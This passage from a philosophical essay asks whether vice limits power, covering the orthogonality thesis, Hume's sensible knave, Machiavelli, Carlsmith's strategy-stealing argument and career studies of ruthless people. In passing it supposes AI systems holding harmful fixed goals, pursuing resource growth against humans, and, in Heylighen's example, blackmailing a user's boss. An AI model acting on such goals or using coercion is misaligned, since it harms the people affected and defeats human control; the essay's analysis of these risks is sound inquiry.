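This is also the best reply to Müller and Cannon's general, who gives up the battle because he wants to win the war. The adult lets the child win at chess because he cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. Both judge a less important goal by a more important one, without stepping outside all of their goals. An agent with only one final goal has nothing more important to judge it by.

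The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies to them at greater length. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so. But suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard it should nearly always keep its goal.

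He describes one exception. A more powerful AI captures the machine and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, the AI offers to make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine agrees because this will result in more paperclips. It changes its goal in response to an outside power's threats and bribes, without any moral insight.

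The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do, rather than simply to make paperclips. This answer protects the thesis by definition, and Häggström later admits that it is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips.

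His reply about the Go program is less convincing. He says that for this program "negative utility" just means winning fewer games, so the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is false. He concludes that an intelligent program would reject it, as it would reject the claim that the moon is green cheese. But the program could surely understand what people mean when they call killing bad. Dung's answer is better because he accepts that the program could understand this and says only that it may not care.

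The obvious difficulty is that people do change their goals after thinking about them. Dung first replies that people's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This doesn't seem quite enough, since hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on something they care about more. His second reply is that humans and AI systems may differ. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, in which a program gets a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts itself to get more. Engineers choose the reward, and they can train a system to excel at collecting rewards for almost anything. Dung admits that nobody knows whether every kind of reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, or whether the point applies to systems that learn in other ways.

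Müller and Cannon also say that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. So even on their view, a machine could be too narrow to question its goals and still have a good deal of power.

### Whether a fixed goal makes an agent less intelligent

Nick Land, a British philosopher, argues in a blog post called *Against Orthogonality* that a fixed goal gets in the way of intelligence itself. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes him as opposing the idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. He thinks the only real final goals are ones that help any intelligence, such as surviving, getting resources and above all becoming more intelligent. In his view, an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself will outcompete one that uses it for anything else,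 such as a machine that has to keep making paperclips.

An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would fall behind if it made them all the time. But a patient one would see that it could make more later by improving itself first. While it did so, it would behave much like Land's ideal AI. It might still fall behind a little, because it would have to check that each improvement left its goal intact. Land thinks such caution is self-defeating. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee, and suggests that anyone who trusts thinking should take it. But Gandhi can think carefully about the pill and decide that the risk isn't worth taking.

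Even if Land is right, his argument doesn't support the claim that evil is impotent. The winner he describes cares about its own intelligence and has no particular concern for people. It would be vicious and extremely powerful, which Land doesn't seem to mind.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has a more hopeful version of the argument. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that an agent needs many values in order to think at all, because values tell it what to ignore. There are about 30 possible moves at each turn in chess, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives

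$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible games, too many for any computer to examine. The real world is far worse. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then how its solutions affect one another. If it replaced wood with metal because of the termites, for example, it would have more trouble with rust. Animals cope because evolution has given them a great many separate likes and dislikes, which direct their attention to what matters. Heylighen concludes that an AI with one overriding goal would be hopelessly inefficient, even at reaching that goal.

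He is right that no agent can examine everything. But chess is an odd example for him to choose, because programs designed only to win have been better at it than any human for years. AlphaZero learned which moves were worth examining by playing against itself, and its only reward came from the result of the game, so a single goal was enough to direct its attention. The real world is much harder than chess, and perhaps an agent does need many values to deal with it, but they needn't be moral ones.

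Heylighen also argues that language models pick up people's values along with their knowledge, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and answer by finding a plausible way to continue a text. If someone asks such a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, he says, it won't suggest using human flesh, since hardly anything people have written would make that a plausible next step. This is reasonable for ordinary requests, but people have also written a great deal about successful frauds and conquests. Heylighen himself says that an AI trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with. He thinks training can prevent this, which suggests that the values don't come automatically with the intelligence.

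These arguments may still bear on what kinds of AI are likely. The orthogonality thesis leaves that question open, although *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that Armstrong's wording can suggest that it doesn't. Dung and Häggström make a good case that a brilliant agent with bad goals is possible. Railton and Heylighen could accept this and still be right that some ways of building an intelligent machine would usually give it decent values.

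### If there are moral truths

Some philosophers think that moral truths are objective, and that nobody can really grasp one without being moved by it. If they are right, a superintelligence might have to be good. As Dung presents it, the argument needs three claims:

- Moral realism: there are objective truths about what agents ought to do.
- It is possible to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
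- Moral internalism: anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.

None of these claims is unusual. In a 2020 survey, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically normal, or accept that other motives can override this motivation. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant way, and its other motives might be stronger.

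Dung grants the strong version for the sake of argument, but replies that it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict what intelligent beings will do. Internalists accept that someone like the amoralist professor of ethics could exist, but say that he isn't making sincere moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call right. Similarly, a club can count only people who pay a subscription as members, but the rule doesn't make anybody pay. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies that it didn't sincerely judge that killing was wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

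An internalist could insist that a superintelligence would know everything, including what "wrong" really means, and so would have to be motivated to avoid doing wrong. This makes the right motives part of the definition of superintelligence. We would then need another word for a machine that predicts and plans better than any human but lacks those motives, and that machine would be just as dangerous.

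Häggström is more willing to concede that the argument might work. He calls the combination of claims it requires the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and says that if it is true, most of his own reasoning about the paperclip machine fails. He is sceptical, but thinks we should give it some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He also points out that a machine that followed the true morality might not spare us. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on this would turn all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure, so people would not survive, even though the machine would have moral knowledge and be virtuous by this standard.

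### When vice distorts the facts

Vice sometimes reduces an agent's power by making the agent wrong about facts. A man who breaks every promise may assume that everyone else does too, and turn down offers from people who would have kept their word. His mistake limits what he can do, but experience can correct it. Railton notes that infants may start by assuming that other minds are like their own, and that they correct this assumption because they need to predict what people will do. A swindler has the same need, and because he makes his living from honest people, he soon learns that they exist.

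People also deceive themselves to feel better about what they do. A landlord who wants to evict forty families may tell himself that they are lazy and stupid. If he comes to believe it, he will be unprepared when they hire a good lawyer. But he needs the story only because part of him still minds about the families. A landlord who didn't mind at all could admit that they were hardworking and intelligent, and plan accordingly. So this kind of self-deception probably damages the judgement of people with some conscience left more than that of people with none. Bostrom's sand-counting machine would have nothing to justify to itself, so it would have no reason of this sort to believe anything false about the people in its way.

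## The view that power is neutral or favours the ruthless

A landlord who has no qualms about evicting forty families has at least one advantage over a landlord who does, because he will stay calm while he does it. Kant says in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that such coolness makes a villain "far more dangerous", and also more abominable, than he would be without it.

Kant argues that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage and persistence are good in many respects, but they can do great harm in someone with a bad will, as can wealth and power. He thinks this is true even of self-control, which the ancients praised without reservation. He also thinks a good will keeps its full worth even if it has no means of carrying out its aims and achieves nothing despite its greatest efforts.

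If Kant is right, moral virtue in itself neither increases nor reduces an agent's power. This is the neutral view, but other writers hold that virtue reduces power.

### Courage in a bad cause

Most of Kant's examples are executive virtues. A person must be able to wait, keep his temper and take risks when necessary, whether he is building a hospital or robbing a bank. He can have these traits without caring about anyone else, so a vicious person can have all of them. If nothing else is necessary for great power, the absolute reading of the impotence claim is false. But other people's trust also helps, and the argument doesn't show that a vicious person can get as much of it as a virtuous person can.

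Some executive virtues may also depend on moral virtue, though the argument from courage applies only to the narrowly selfish. Courage means accepting danger for the sake of something, and a man who cares only about his own life and comfort will find little worth the danger. But a fanatic will risk his life for a cause, and an ambitious man for a throne. Bostrom's sand-counting machine isn't narrowly selfish either, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

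Peter Geach and Philippa Foot, two British philosophers who helped revive the study of the virtues, objected to calling a villain's boldness a virtue. Geach wrote in *The Virtues* (1977) that courage in a bad cause is no virtue, and that he would rather not call it courage at all. Foot, in *Virtues and Vices* (1978), considered a murderer who faces real danger to kill someone. She accepted that he may have courage, but said that it doesn't act as a virtue in him, just as a poison doesn't act as a poison everywhere.

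Suppose two burglars crossing a row of rooftops come to a gap. One freezes and the other jumps. Geach can refuse to call the jump courageous, and we could say instead that the second burglar has nerve. But that nerve still got him across, and the change of word makes the family asleep below him no safer. If courage means nerve in a good cause, then no villain is courageous by definition, but a villain may still have as much nerve as anyone and lack only the good cause.

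Geach and Foot weren't trying to show that bad people are weak, so this is no objection to them. Anyone using their view for that purpose would have to show that nerve is less reliable in bad people. A burglar who jumps for money may not jump for less, but the same is probably true of an honest roofer.

### Hume's sensible knave

Near the end of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume describes a wrongdoer he calls a sensible knave. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. He keeps his promises and pays his debts, and cheats only when he will gain a good deal, nobody will find out, and society will carry on much as before. A shopkeeper of this kind returns an overpayment if the customer might count his change, but keeps it if the customer is drunk.

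A man who cheats only rarely gets most of what virtue could bring him, and he also keeps what he gains by cheating. People lend him money and recommend him to their friends because he nearly always behaves as an honest man would. Gauthier replies that others can often tell what such people are like, but this reply has less force against someone who gives them so little to notice.

How well the knave does depends on how well he judges risks. Let *g* be what he gains by cheating if nobody finds out, *L* what he loses if somebody does, and *p* the chance that somebody will. Cheating pays on average if

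$$(1-p)\,g > p\,L, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If someone stands to gain £1,000 by cheating and his good name is worth £50,000 to him, he should cheat only when the chance of being caught is below about 2%. At 1%, he gains £490 on average. If he thinks the chance is 1% but it is really 3%, he loses £530 on average. Even if the chance really is 1% each time, cheating fifty times gives him about a 40% chance of being caught at least once.

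Hume similarly says that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often give in to some larger temptation and lose their reputation for good. This is probably true of most knaves. But giving in is a failure of self-control and judgement, so a knave with more of these executive virtues would be in less danger.

Hume's main reply is that honest people hate treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, which *Is Every Man a Knave?* compares with Aristotle's view that virtuous people enjoy doing right. Hume admits that he would find it hard to satisfy someone who still wanted an argument. Gauthier thought this admission was enough for the knave to win the argument, but Annette Baier sided with Hume. She points out that people who are not knaves have a different psychology, and that their true interest is to go on abhorring secret dishonesty. This gives honest people a good reason to stay honest,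 but it doesn't make the knave less able to get what he wants.

*A 'Sensible Knave'?* (2012) finds a character of this type in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. Mr Elliot, the heir to a baronet, has excellent manners and speaks sensibly about everything. Anne Elliot distrusts him a little because he is agreeable to everybody, but she learns the truth only because an old schoolfriend, whose husband he helped to ruin, happens to be living in Bath. The article argues that Austen goes further than Hume in thinking that, leaving aside any life after death, selfish people could rationally indulge in vices besides injustice and still hope to be reasonably happy.

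Hume's knave does limited damage, because he needs the society he cheats. But his rule, to cheat only when it is safe, doesn't limit the size of the fraud. A general might obey the constitution for thirty years because disobeying it would get him shot. His good behaviour would help him rise, and if he ended up commanding so many troops that nobody could punish him, he would follow the same rule and take over the country.

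### Thrasymachus on complete injustice

In Book I of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus argues that a just man always comes off worse than an unjust one. The just man leaves a business partnership with less and pays more tax on the same property. If he holds public office, his own affairs suffer, and his relatives dislike him because he won't do them improper favours. People punish burglars and kidnappers, but they call a man happy if he enslaves a whole city. Thrasymachus concludes that injustice on a large enough scale is stronger and freer than justice.

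Socrates then asks whether justice is a virtue and injustice a vice. In Shorey's translation of Plato, Thrasymachus answers that justice is "a most noble simplicity" and injustice is "goodness of judgement". Aristotle holds the opposite view, that good judgement about how to live requires moral virtue. Thrasymachus also treats injustice itself as the skill, whereas Kant treats a villain's useful abilities as separate from his bad will.

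Before his argument about thieves who fall out, Socrates tries another reply. The just man wants to outdo only unjust people, while the unjust man wants to outdo everyone. A musician tuning a lyre doesn't try to tighten the strings more than another musician would, and a doctor doesn't try to outdo other doctors in prescribing food and drink. Only ignorant people try to outdo everyone, so the unjust man resembles the ignorant and the just man resembles the wise.

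Shorey calls this a verbal fallacy in a note, though he thinks the conclusion is sound. A lyre string has a right tension, and tightening it further makes it worse, but contests have no such point. A good wrestler wants to outdo other good wrestlers, and a good general other good generals. Competition for power seems much more like wrestling than like tuning a lyre.

A different problem with Thrasymachus's argument is that he considers only the tyrants who succeeded. Many people have plotted to enslave a city and been executed for it, and no one called them happy. His speech shows that great injustice can benefit the unjust enormously, but to show that it tends to, he would have to count the failures too.

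### Machiavelli and Agathocles

Niccolò Machiavelli served the republic of Florence for fourteen years as an official and envoy. He wrote *The Prince* in about 1513, after the Medici family had returned to power, dismissed him and had him tortured. In chapter 15 he says that a man who always tries to act virtuously will be ruined among so many people who don't. He concludes that a prince who wants to keep his position has to "know how to do wrong", and do it or not as circumstances require.

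One argument that virtue can't add to a prince's power is that an unscrupulous prince can do whatever a good prince would do, and other things besides. But if his neighbours know that he breaks treaties, they won't sign any with him, so he loses an option that a good prince has. Machiavelli's answer, in chapter 18 of *The Prince*, is that a prince need not be merciful, faithful, humane, upright and religious, but must seem to be all of these. Everyone sees what he appears to be, and few find out what he is. Machiavelli says that Pope Alexander VI did nothing but deceive people and always found victims. Some people had evidently noticed, since an Italian proverb held that Alexander never did what he said, but Machiavelli thinks he got what he wanted anyway.

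Machiavelli attaches a condition to this advice. If all men were good, he says, a prince should keep his word, but they are bad and will break theirs to him. His claim that virtue reduces a prince's power is therefore about a world with many treacherous people in it, as he presumably thought sixteenth-century Italy was.

His ancient example is Agathocles, a potter's son who rose through the army to become praetor of Syracuse, the greatest Greek city in Sicily. According to chapter 8 of *The Prince*, Agathocles came to an understanding with Hamilcar, a Carthaginian general fighting in Sicily. One morning he assembled the senate and the people as if to discuss public business. At a signal, his soldiers killed all the senators and the richest citizens, and he took control of the city. Carthage later defeated him twice and besieged Syracuse. He left part of his army to defend the city and invaded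 Africa with the rest, which forced the Carthaginians to lift the siege and leave Sicily to him.

Machiavelli admires Agathocles's courage and endurance, and sees no reason to rank him below any other captain. But he also says that killing fellow citizens and betraying friends "may gain empire, but not glory". He refuses to call such conduct *virtù*, which one translation renders here as "talent" and another as "virtue". The word covers energy, skill and courage, so it is closer to executive virtue than to moral virtue, and elsewhere in the chapter he applies it to Agathocles himself. He may mean that Agathocles had *virtù* but that the treachery was no part of it, though scholars disagree about his verdict. On any reading, Agathocles had great abilities and used them to kill the senators.

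Agathocles suffered more setbacks than this suggests. Diodorus, who gives the fullest ancient account of his career, says that the African war ended in disaster. Agathocles sailed home in secret and abandoned his army, and the soldiers killed the two sons he had left behind. Carthage kept the west of Sicily in the peace that followed, and Agathocles also had to fight an army of Syracusan exiles for years. Diodorus drew on a writer whom Agathocles had banished, so he may have exaggerated these failures. Still, Agathocles ruled for nearly thirty years and died an old man, which is hard to reconcile with the absolute reading of the impotence claim.

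### When cruelty stops working

Machiavelli thinks that whether cruelty keeps a ruler in power depends on how he uses it. This is how he explains why Agathocles lasted so long when many other cruel rulers soon fell. A ruler uses cruelty well if he does it all at once, because his safety requires it, and then stops unless he can turn it to his subjects' advantage. He uses it badly if he starts with a little and adds to it over time. His subjects then keep expecting new injuries and never feel safe with him, so he always has to keep a knife in his hand. Machiavelli recommends inflicting injuries all at once and giving out benefits slowly, so that people enjoy them for longer.

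Machiavelli sets other limits. In chapter 17 of *The Prince* he says it is safer for a prince to be feared than loved, but that the prince must not make people hate him, and so should leave their property and women alone. In chapter 18 he says a prince should not depart from the good if he can avoid it.

A ruler could observe most of these limits without kindness, since they mainly require him to know what he wants and stop when he has it. They would be hard for a malicious ruler to observe because, unlike an indifferent one, he enjoys hurting people and so has a reason to go on after it stops being useful. On Machiavelli's account, a ruler who does this will lose his state.

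In chapter 17 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli even argues that cruelty can be the kinder policy. Cesare Borgia used it to bring order to the Romagna, a violent region of northern Italy. The Florentines wanted to avoid a reputation for cruelty, so they let rival factions destroy the town of Pistoia. Machiavelli concludes that Borgia was the more merciful. If he is right, Florentine squeamishness ruined Pistoia, but squeamishness isn't the same as virtue. A good government might have sent in troops to protect the town's people.

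Machiavelli's modern example of a wicked rise to power is Oliverotto da Fermo, an orphan brought up by his uncle. Oliverotto came home with a hundred horsemen, gave a banquet for his uncle and the leading citizens, and had them all killed. He ruled Fermo for a year and frightened his neighbours. Then Borgia tricked him into a meeting at Sinigalia and had him strangled. Within a year Borgia lost nearly everything too, after his father died and he accepted the promises of a new pope, Julius II. Deceivers apparently have no special protection against other deceivers. Among such men, the average career may be short, even if the one in power at any moment is always ruthless.

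### Values that seek only growth

Julius could beat Borgia by being in a stronger position, without having better or worse values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked what happens when values do make the difference. In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco on what the world might look like long after people build AI systems as capable as themselves, he asked whether goodness can compete. Power wins competitions, and power isn't the same as goodness. So perhaps anyone who trades some goodness for power is more likely to win, and after enough competition no goodness will be left.

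Carlsmith sets aside the problem that human workers won't be able to compete with machines. A parent can pay a guard to protect her children, and the guard's work then serves her values. People's values might likewise direct the work of far more capable AI systems. He also sets aside cases like arms races, which leave every side worse off than necessary, because everyone involved has a reason to agree to stop.

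He worries most about agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls them locusts, though he came to regret the word during the talk. A locust spends all its resources on growth, whereas a good agent spends some on other things it cares about, such as leisure, beauty or looking after the weak.

A small difference of this kind can become very large. Suppose that two agents start with equal resources and earn the same return on them, but one gives away a fraction *s* of its resources every year. After *t* years it has

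$$(1-s)^t$$

times as much as the other. If it gives away 1% a year, it has about 37% as much as its rival after a century, and less than 1% as much after five centuries. Neither agent has to attack the other for this to happen.

### Copying whatever works

The obvious reply is that the good agent could save its money and be generous later. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano generalised this idea. He proposes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much flexible influence, the kind that is useful for almost any purpose.

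The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, having an extra mark on the board never hurts a player. If the second player had a sure way of winning, the first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and use that method herself. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian who competes against a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Both need energy, materials and defences, so the utilitarian can do everything the machine does until the end, and then make happiness instead of paperclips. If the assumption is true, good values are not a disadvantage in a long competition, which would support the view that power is neutral.

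Saving resources for later works best for agents who don't mind waiting. A utilitarian who cares only about the total amount of happiness over all of time can let people go hungry for a century if the savings will feed more people later. Someone who is kind in the ordinary way can't do this, because the people who are hungry now will be dead by then. Moral virtue includes treating people rightly in the meantime, so a virtuous agent can't use some strategies that a machine could.

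Carlsmith imagines a race to settle the universe in which an agent can burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip machine would rather make the galaxy into paperclips, so it would gladly agree with the utilitarian that neither of them should burn it. A locust has no use for the galaxy except as fuel, so it will burn the galaxy and refuse any such agreement. If the utilitarian does the same, it will have no resources left for doing good.

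Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while their rivals do all three.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny, which is a cost only to those who object to it.
- Good agents may have to protect human beings, who are frail and easy to attack.
- Some agents may not care whether their successors share their values, and so save the expense of making sure.
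- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
- Careless agents may act sooner, even if they would have regretted it on reflection.

Copying a strategy also requires understanding it. In the discussion below Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected that people make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, that an AI that defers to them will repeat those mistakes, and that they may be unable to follow a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that people could tell the AI to make money for them and keep them in control of the result, instead of telling it to start a car company because they have heard that those are profitable. But he granted that people might hand over their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

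The weakness of Carlsmith's case is that he chooses whichever rival values would do best against good ones. When a questioner at the talk pointed out that a bad agent might have scruples or vulnerabilities of its own, Carlsmith agreed that he was cheating a little. Good values very probably have a disadvantage against some possible rival, but a rival that would beat them may never appear. Carlsmith also doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. No one can make a deal with a locust-like agent, so everyone else has a reason to combine against it while it is still small.

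Another questioner suggested that competition often rewards goodness, as when firms compete to give customers what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve people in proportion to what they can pay, so competition helps good values only as long as the people who hold them have money. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would probably need some limits on competition. Such limits alarm him too, because whoever enforced them might become a tyrant.

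### No relation, or a negative one

On the neutral view, moral virtue and power have no relation once we allow for other differences. Among a thousand people who were equally brave, patient, clever and lucky, the kind ones would have about as much power as the unkind ones. Kind and unkind people could still fare differently in ordinary life, where these other traits vary. For example, if parents who teach their children kindness also tend to teach them patience, kind people will on average get more done, but only because of the patience.

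Those who think virtue reduces power disagree about the shape of the relation. For Thrasymachus, power should keep rising as injustice becomes more complete. For Machiavelli, it should be highest among princes who can be good or cruel as the occasion requires, and low among those who are always good or habitually cruel. On Carlsmith's argument, the disadvantage of goodness may be very small at first but should grow as competition gets longer and fiercer, so it might not be visible in a few centuries of human history.

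Studies of ruthless people's careers can partly test this view. But Hume and Machiavelli expect the most successful wrongdoers to look honest, so a study that relied on people's reputations would count Hume's "sensible knave" among the virtuous.

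## Evidence from the careers of ruthless people

Hume's knave is one problem for a study that asks people about their boss's character. Another is that power may make people behave worse, so a bullying chief executive may have been quite pleasant as a trainee. To find out whether nastiness helps people rise, researchers have to measure it before anyone has any power, then see who gains it.

### Disagreeable students fourteen years later

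Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, studied two groups of American students who had filled in a personality questionnaire for extra course credit. One of the traits it measured was disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. In 2018, an average of about 14 years later, the researchers tracked the students down and asked about their jobs.

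The 457 people in the first group reported how much influence they had over important decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in their organisation. The researchers combined the answers into a single score for power.

Students who were one standard deviation more extraverted than average went on to have about a quarter of a standard deviation more power. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average.) For disagreeableness, the difference was only 0.045 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.14, so it could easily be zero. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than the very nice or the very nasty. The result was similar for men and women, and in combative and friendly workplaces.

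The second group had 214 people, and this time 540 of their co-workers rated them too. The figure for disagreeableness was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.15. To see why disagreeableness made so little difference, the researchers also asked how each person behaved at work. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two things show no tendency to rise or fall together.

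| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with disagreeableness as a student |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Caring about others and helping them | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| Building useful alliances | 0.49 | −0.09 |
| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size. The first two explain the result. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with more power, but they were also less generous, which was associated with less. Anderson and colleagues estimated the gain from intimidation at 0.11 and the loss from lower generosity at 0.16, and concluded that the two roughly cancelled out.

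This result counts against Thrasymachus, who expected the unjust man to come out ahead, and against the statistical reading of the impotence claim, on which he should have fallen behind. It also doesn't support the neutral view that a bad character makes no difference, because a bad character seems to have had two opposing effects here that happened to be about the same size. The balance might be different elsewhere, since a gangster can probably gain more by frightening people than an accountant can.

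In the table, intimidation and generosity were both associated with power, so a person who could frighten his rivals and be generous to everyone else might do better than either the nice or the nasty. This is close to Machiavelli's advice to be good or cruel as the occasion requires. Disagreeable people seem to be bad at following it, since they are unpleasant even to people whose help they need.

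Anderson and colleagues write that "nasty individuals reach the top just as often as nice individuals." This goes a little beyond their evidence. The people they followed were about 38 on average, so few of them can have reached the top of a large organization. All of them had also attended selective American universities. The studies show only that disagreeable graduates do about as well as others in the first half of a professional career.

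### Senators

Cameron Anderson noted in Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings don't directly concern electoral politics. He suspected that disagreeable politicians would have trouble keeping the alliances they need. A group led by the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke had already looked for a similar effect in the United States Senate.

Ten Brinke and colleagues (2016), in *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate*, studied all 151 people who served as senators between 1989 and 1998. As Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power* describes, they randomly picked one video of each senator from each two-year Congress, 502 in all, and trained assistants watched the first minute of each video. The assistants checked the senators' body language and manner for signs of virtues such as courage and humility, and of vices such as a lack of empathy or pleasure in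 other people's misfortunes.

The researchers measured a senator's influence by how many colleagues co-sponsored the senator's bills. They tried to separate real collaboration from symbolic support because, as *Study shows virtues, not vices, lead to more effective political leadership* (2016) explains, a symbolic bill tends to attract a large proportion of the Senate. Senators who showed signs of virtue gained influence after they took on leadership roles. Those who showed signs of vice, especially psychopathy, gained no influence or lost some.

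Psychopathy here means a set of traits that anyone can have to some degree, including callousness, deceit and impulsiveness. The researchers did not diagnose any senator with a disorder.

The finding fits Plato's argument about thieves quite well. A senator has one vote in a hundred and can't order the other ninety-nine around, so he depends on their goodwill. But a minute of video shows how virtuous a senator looks, and a politician with good enough manners could look virtuous without caring about anybody, as Mr Elliot does in *Persuasion*.

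The sample is also a problem, because everyone in it had already won a seat in the Senate and so had more power than nearly anyone else. If ruthlessness helps people win elections and then makes them less popular with their colleagues, the study would show only the second effect. Gaining co-sponsors is only part of a senator's power. A senator who blocks a popular bill for years may affect the country more than one who gathers co-sponsors for his own bills.

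### Hedge fund managers

A hedge fund manager depends less on his colleagues' goodwill. He invests other people's money, often in risky ways. If lack of feeling is ever an advantage, it should be when he has to take a large loss calmly or profit from someone else's loss.

Ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner (2018), in *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors*, tested this with recorded interviews of 101 managers. They looked for non-verbal signs of psychopathy, narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration) and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people), which psychologists call the dark triad. They then compared the managers' scores with the returns on their main funds from October 2005 to September 2015.

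The funds returned an average of 7.27% a year, according to the trade publication HedgeNordic. Managers in the top 16% for psychopathy returned 0.88 percentage points a year less than that. Narcissistic managers earned lower returns for the risk they took.

Over ten years, $100 growing at 7.27% a year becomes about $202, while at 6.39% it becomes about $186. Clients would notice the difference, but it hardly makes the ruthless managers failures. HedgeNordic reports that the average hedge fund returned only 4.36% a year over the same period, which would have turned $100 into about $153. The most psychopathic managers did worse than the others in a very successful sample, but they still comfortably beat the industry average.

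The ten years also included the financial crisis of 2008, when reckless investors probably suffered more than usual. In a passage quoted in a 2018 MetaFilter post, the researchers acknowledge that dark triad traits may be associated with better results in other periods.

Returns are also an imperfect measure of power. The median manager in the group managed $4.64 billion. A charming manager who earns 6% may persuade clients to trust him with more money than a dull one who earns 7%, and he would then have more effect on the markets.

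### Getting the job and doing it well

Studying leadership makes it easier to separate winning power from using it well. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) conducted a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. They used 92 studies, according to Iowa State University (2018), to examine whether people with psychopathic traits were more likely to become leaders and whether they led well.

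In research that Karen Landay and Peter Harms summarized for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective once they did. Effectiveness was mostly rated by bosses, colleagues, subordinates and the leaders themselves. Landay and Harms add that employees "really, really disliked" such leaders.

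The first finding counts only slightly against the impotence claim. A leader everybody rates as mediocre still decides who gets a pay rise and which factory closes. The second finding supports the claim if bad leaders get less done, but it may partly reflect people giving low marks to bosses they dislike.

The advantage also depends on what counts as becoming a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reviews this research and reports that psychopathy was associated with the number of leadership posts people had held, but not with their colleagues' ratings of who led informally. So psychopathic people may be better at getting appointed than at getting their equals to follow them. This would make sense if they behave well in front of the people who appoint them. *Morality in careers* (Zwarg, Fladerer and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that employees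 and peers care more about ethics than the people who decide promotions do.

The effects also differed by gender. Men with psychopathic traits were more likely to become leaders, and raters judged women with these traits, but not men, to be less effective. Harms commented that "men are getting away with it". If people punish ruthlessness in one sex and overlook it in the other, some of the disadvantage of being ruthless comes from convention, and a different convention could increase or reduce it.

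### Boldness, impulsiveness and meanness

Psychopathy scores are an awkward test of whether evil is impotent, because they combine traits that need to be considered separately. Iowa State University lists three elements of the psychopathic profile: boldness, disinhibition (impulsiveness) and meanness (a lack of empathy). Boldness is close to courage and impulsiveness is a lack of self-control, so both concern executive virtue, and only meanness is a lack of moral virtue.

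A brave, decent person with a quick temper could therefore get a high score, and so could a patient poisoner who has no feelings about anyone. We can't learn much about meanness from a study that adds the three traits together.

*Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work* measured boldness, meanness and impulsiveness separately, then measured how the same people were doing at work some time later. Bolder people later reported better performance, with a coefficient of 0.32, and less burnout. Employees described bold managers as less abusive than others, and mean or impulsive managers as more abusive. Landay and Harms suspect that boldness also explains another of their results, in which leaders with a moderate level of psychopathic traits seemed to do better than those with very little or a great deal.

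The most recent large meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) combined 166 samples with a total of 49,350 people. It found that psychopathy substantially reduced job performance and willingness to help colleagues, and increased sabotage, bullying and neglect of duties. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) had found only weak effects on performance.

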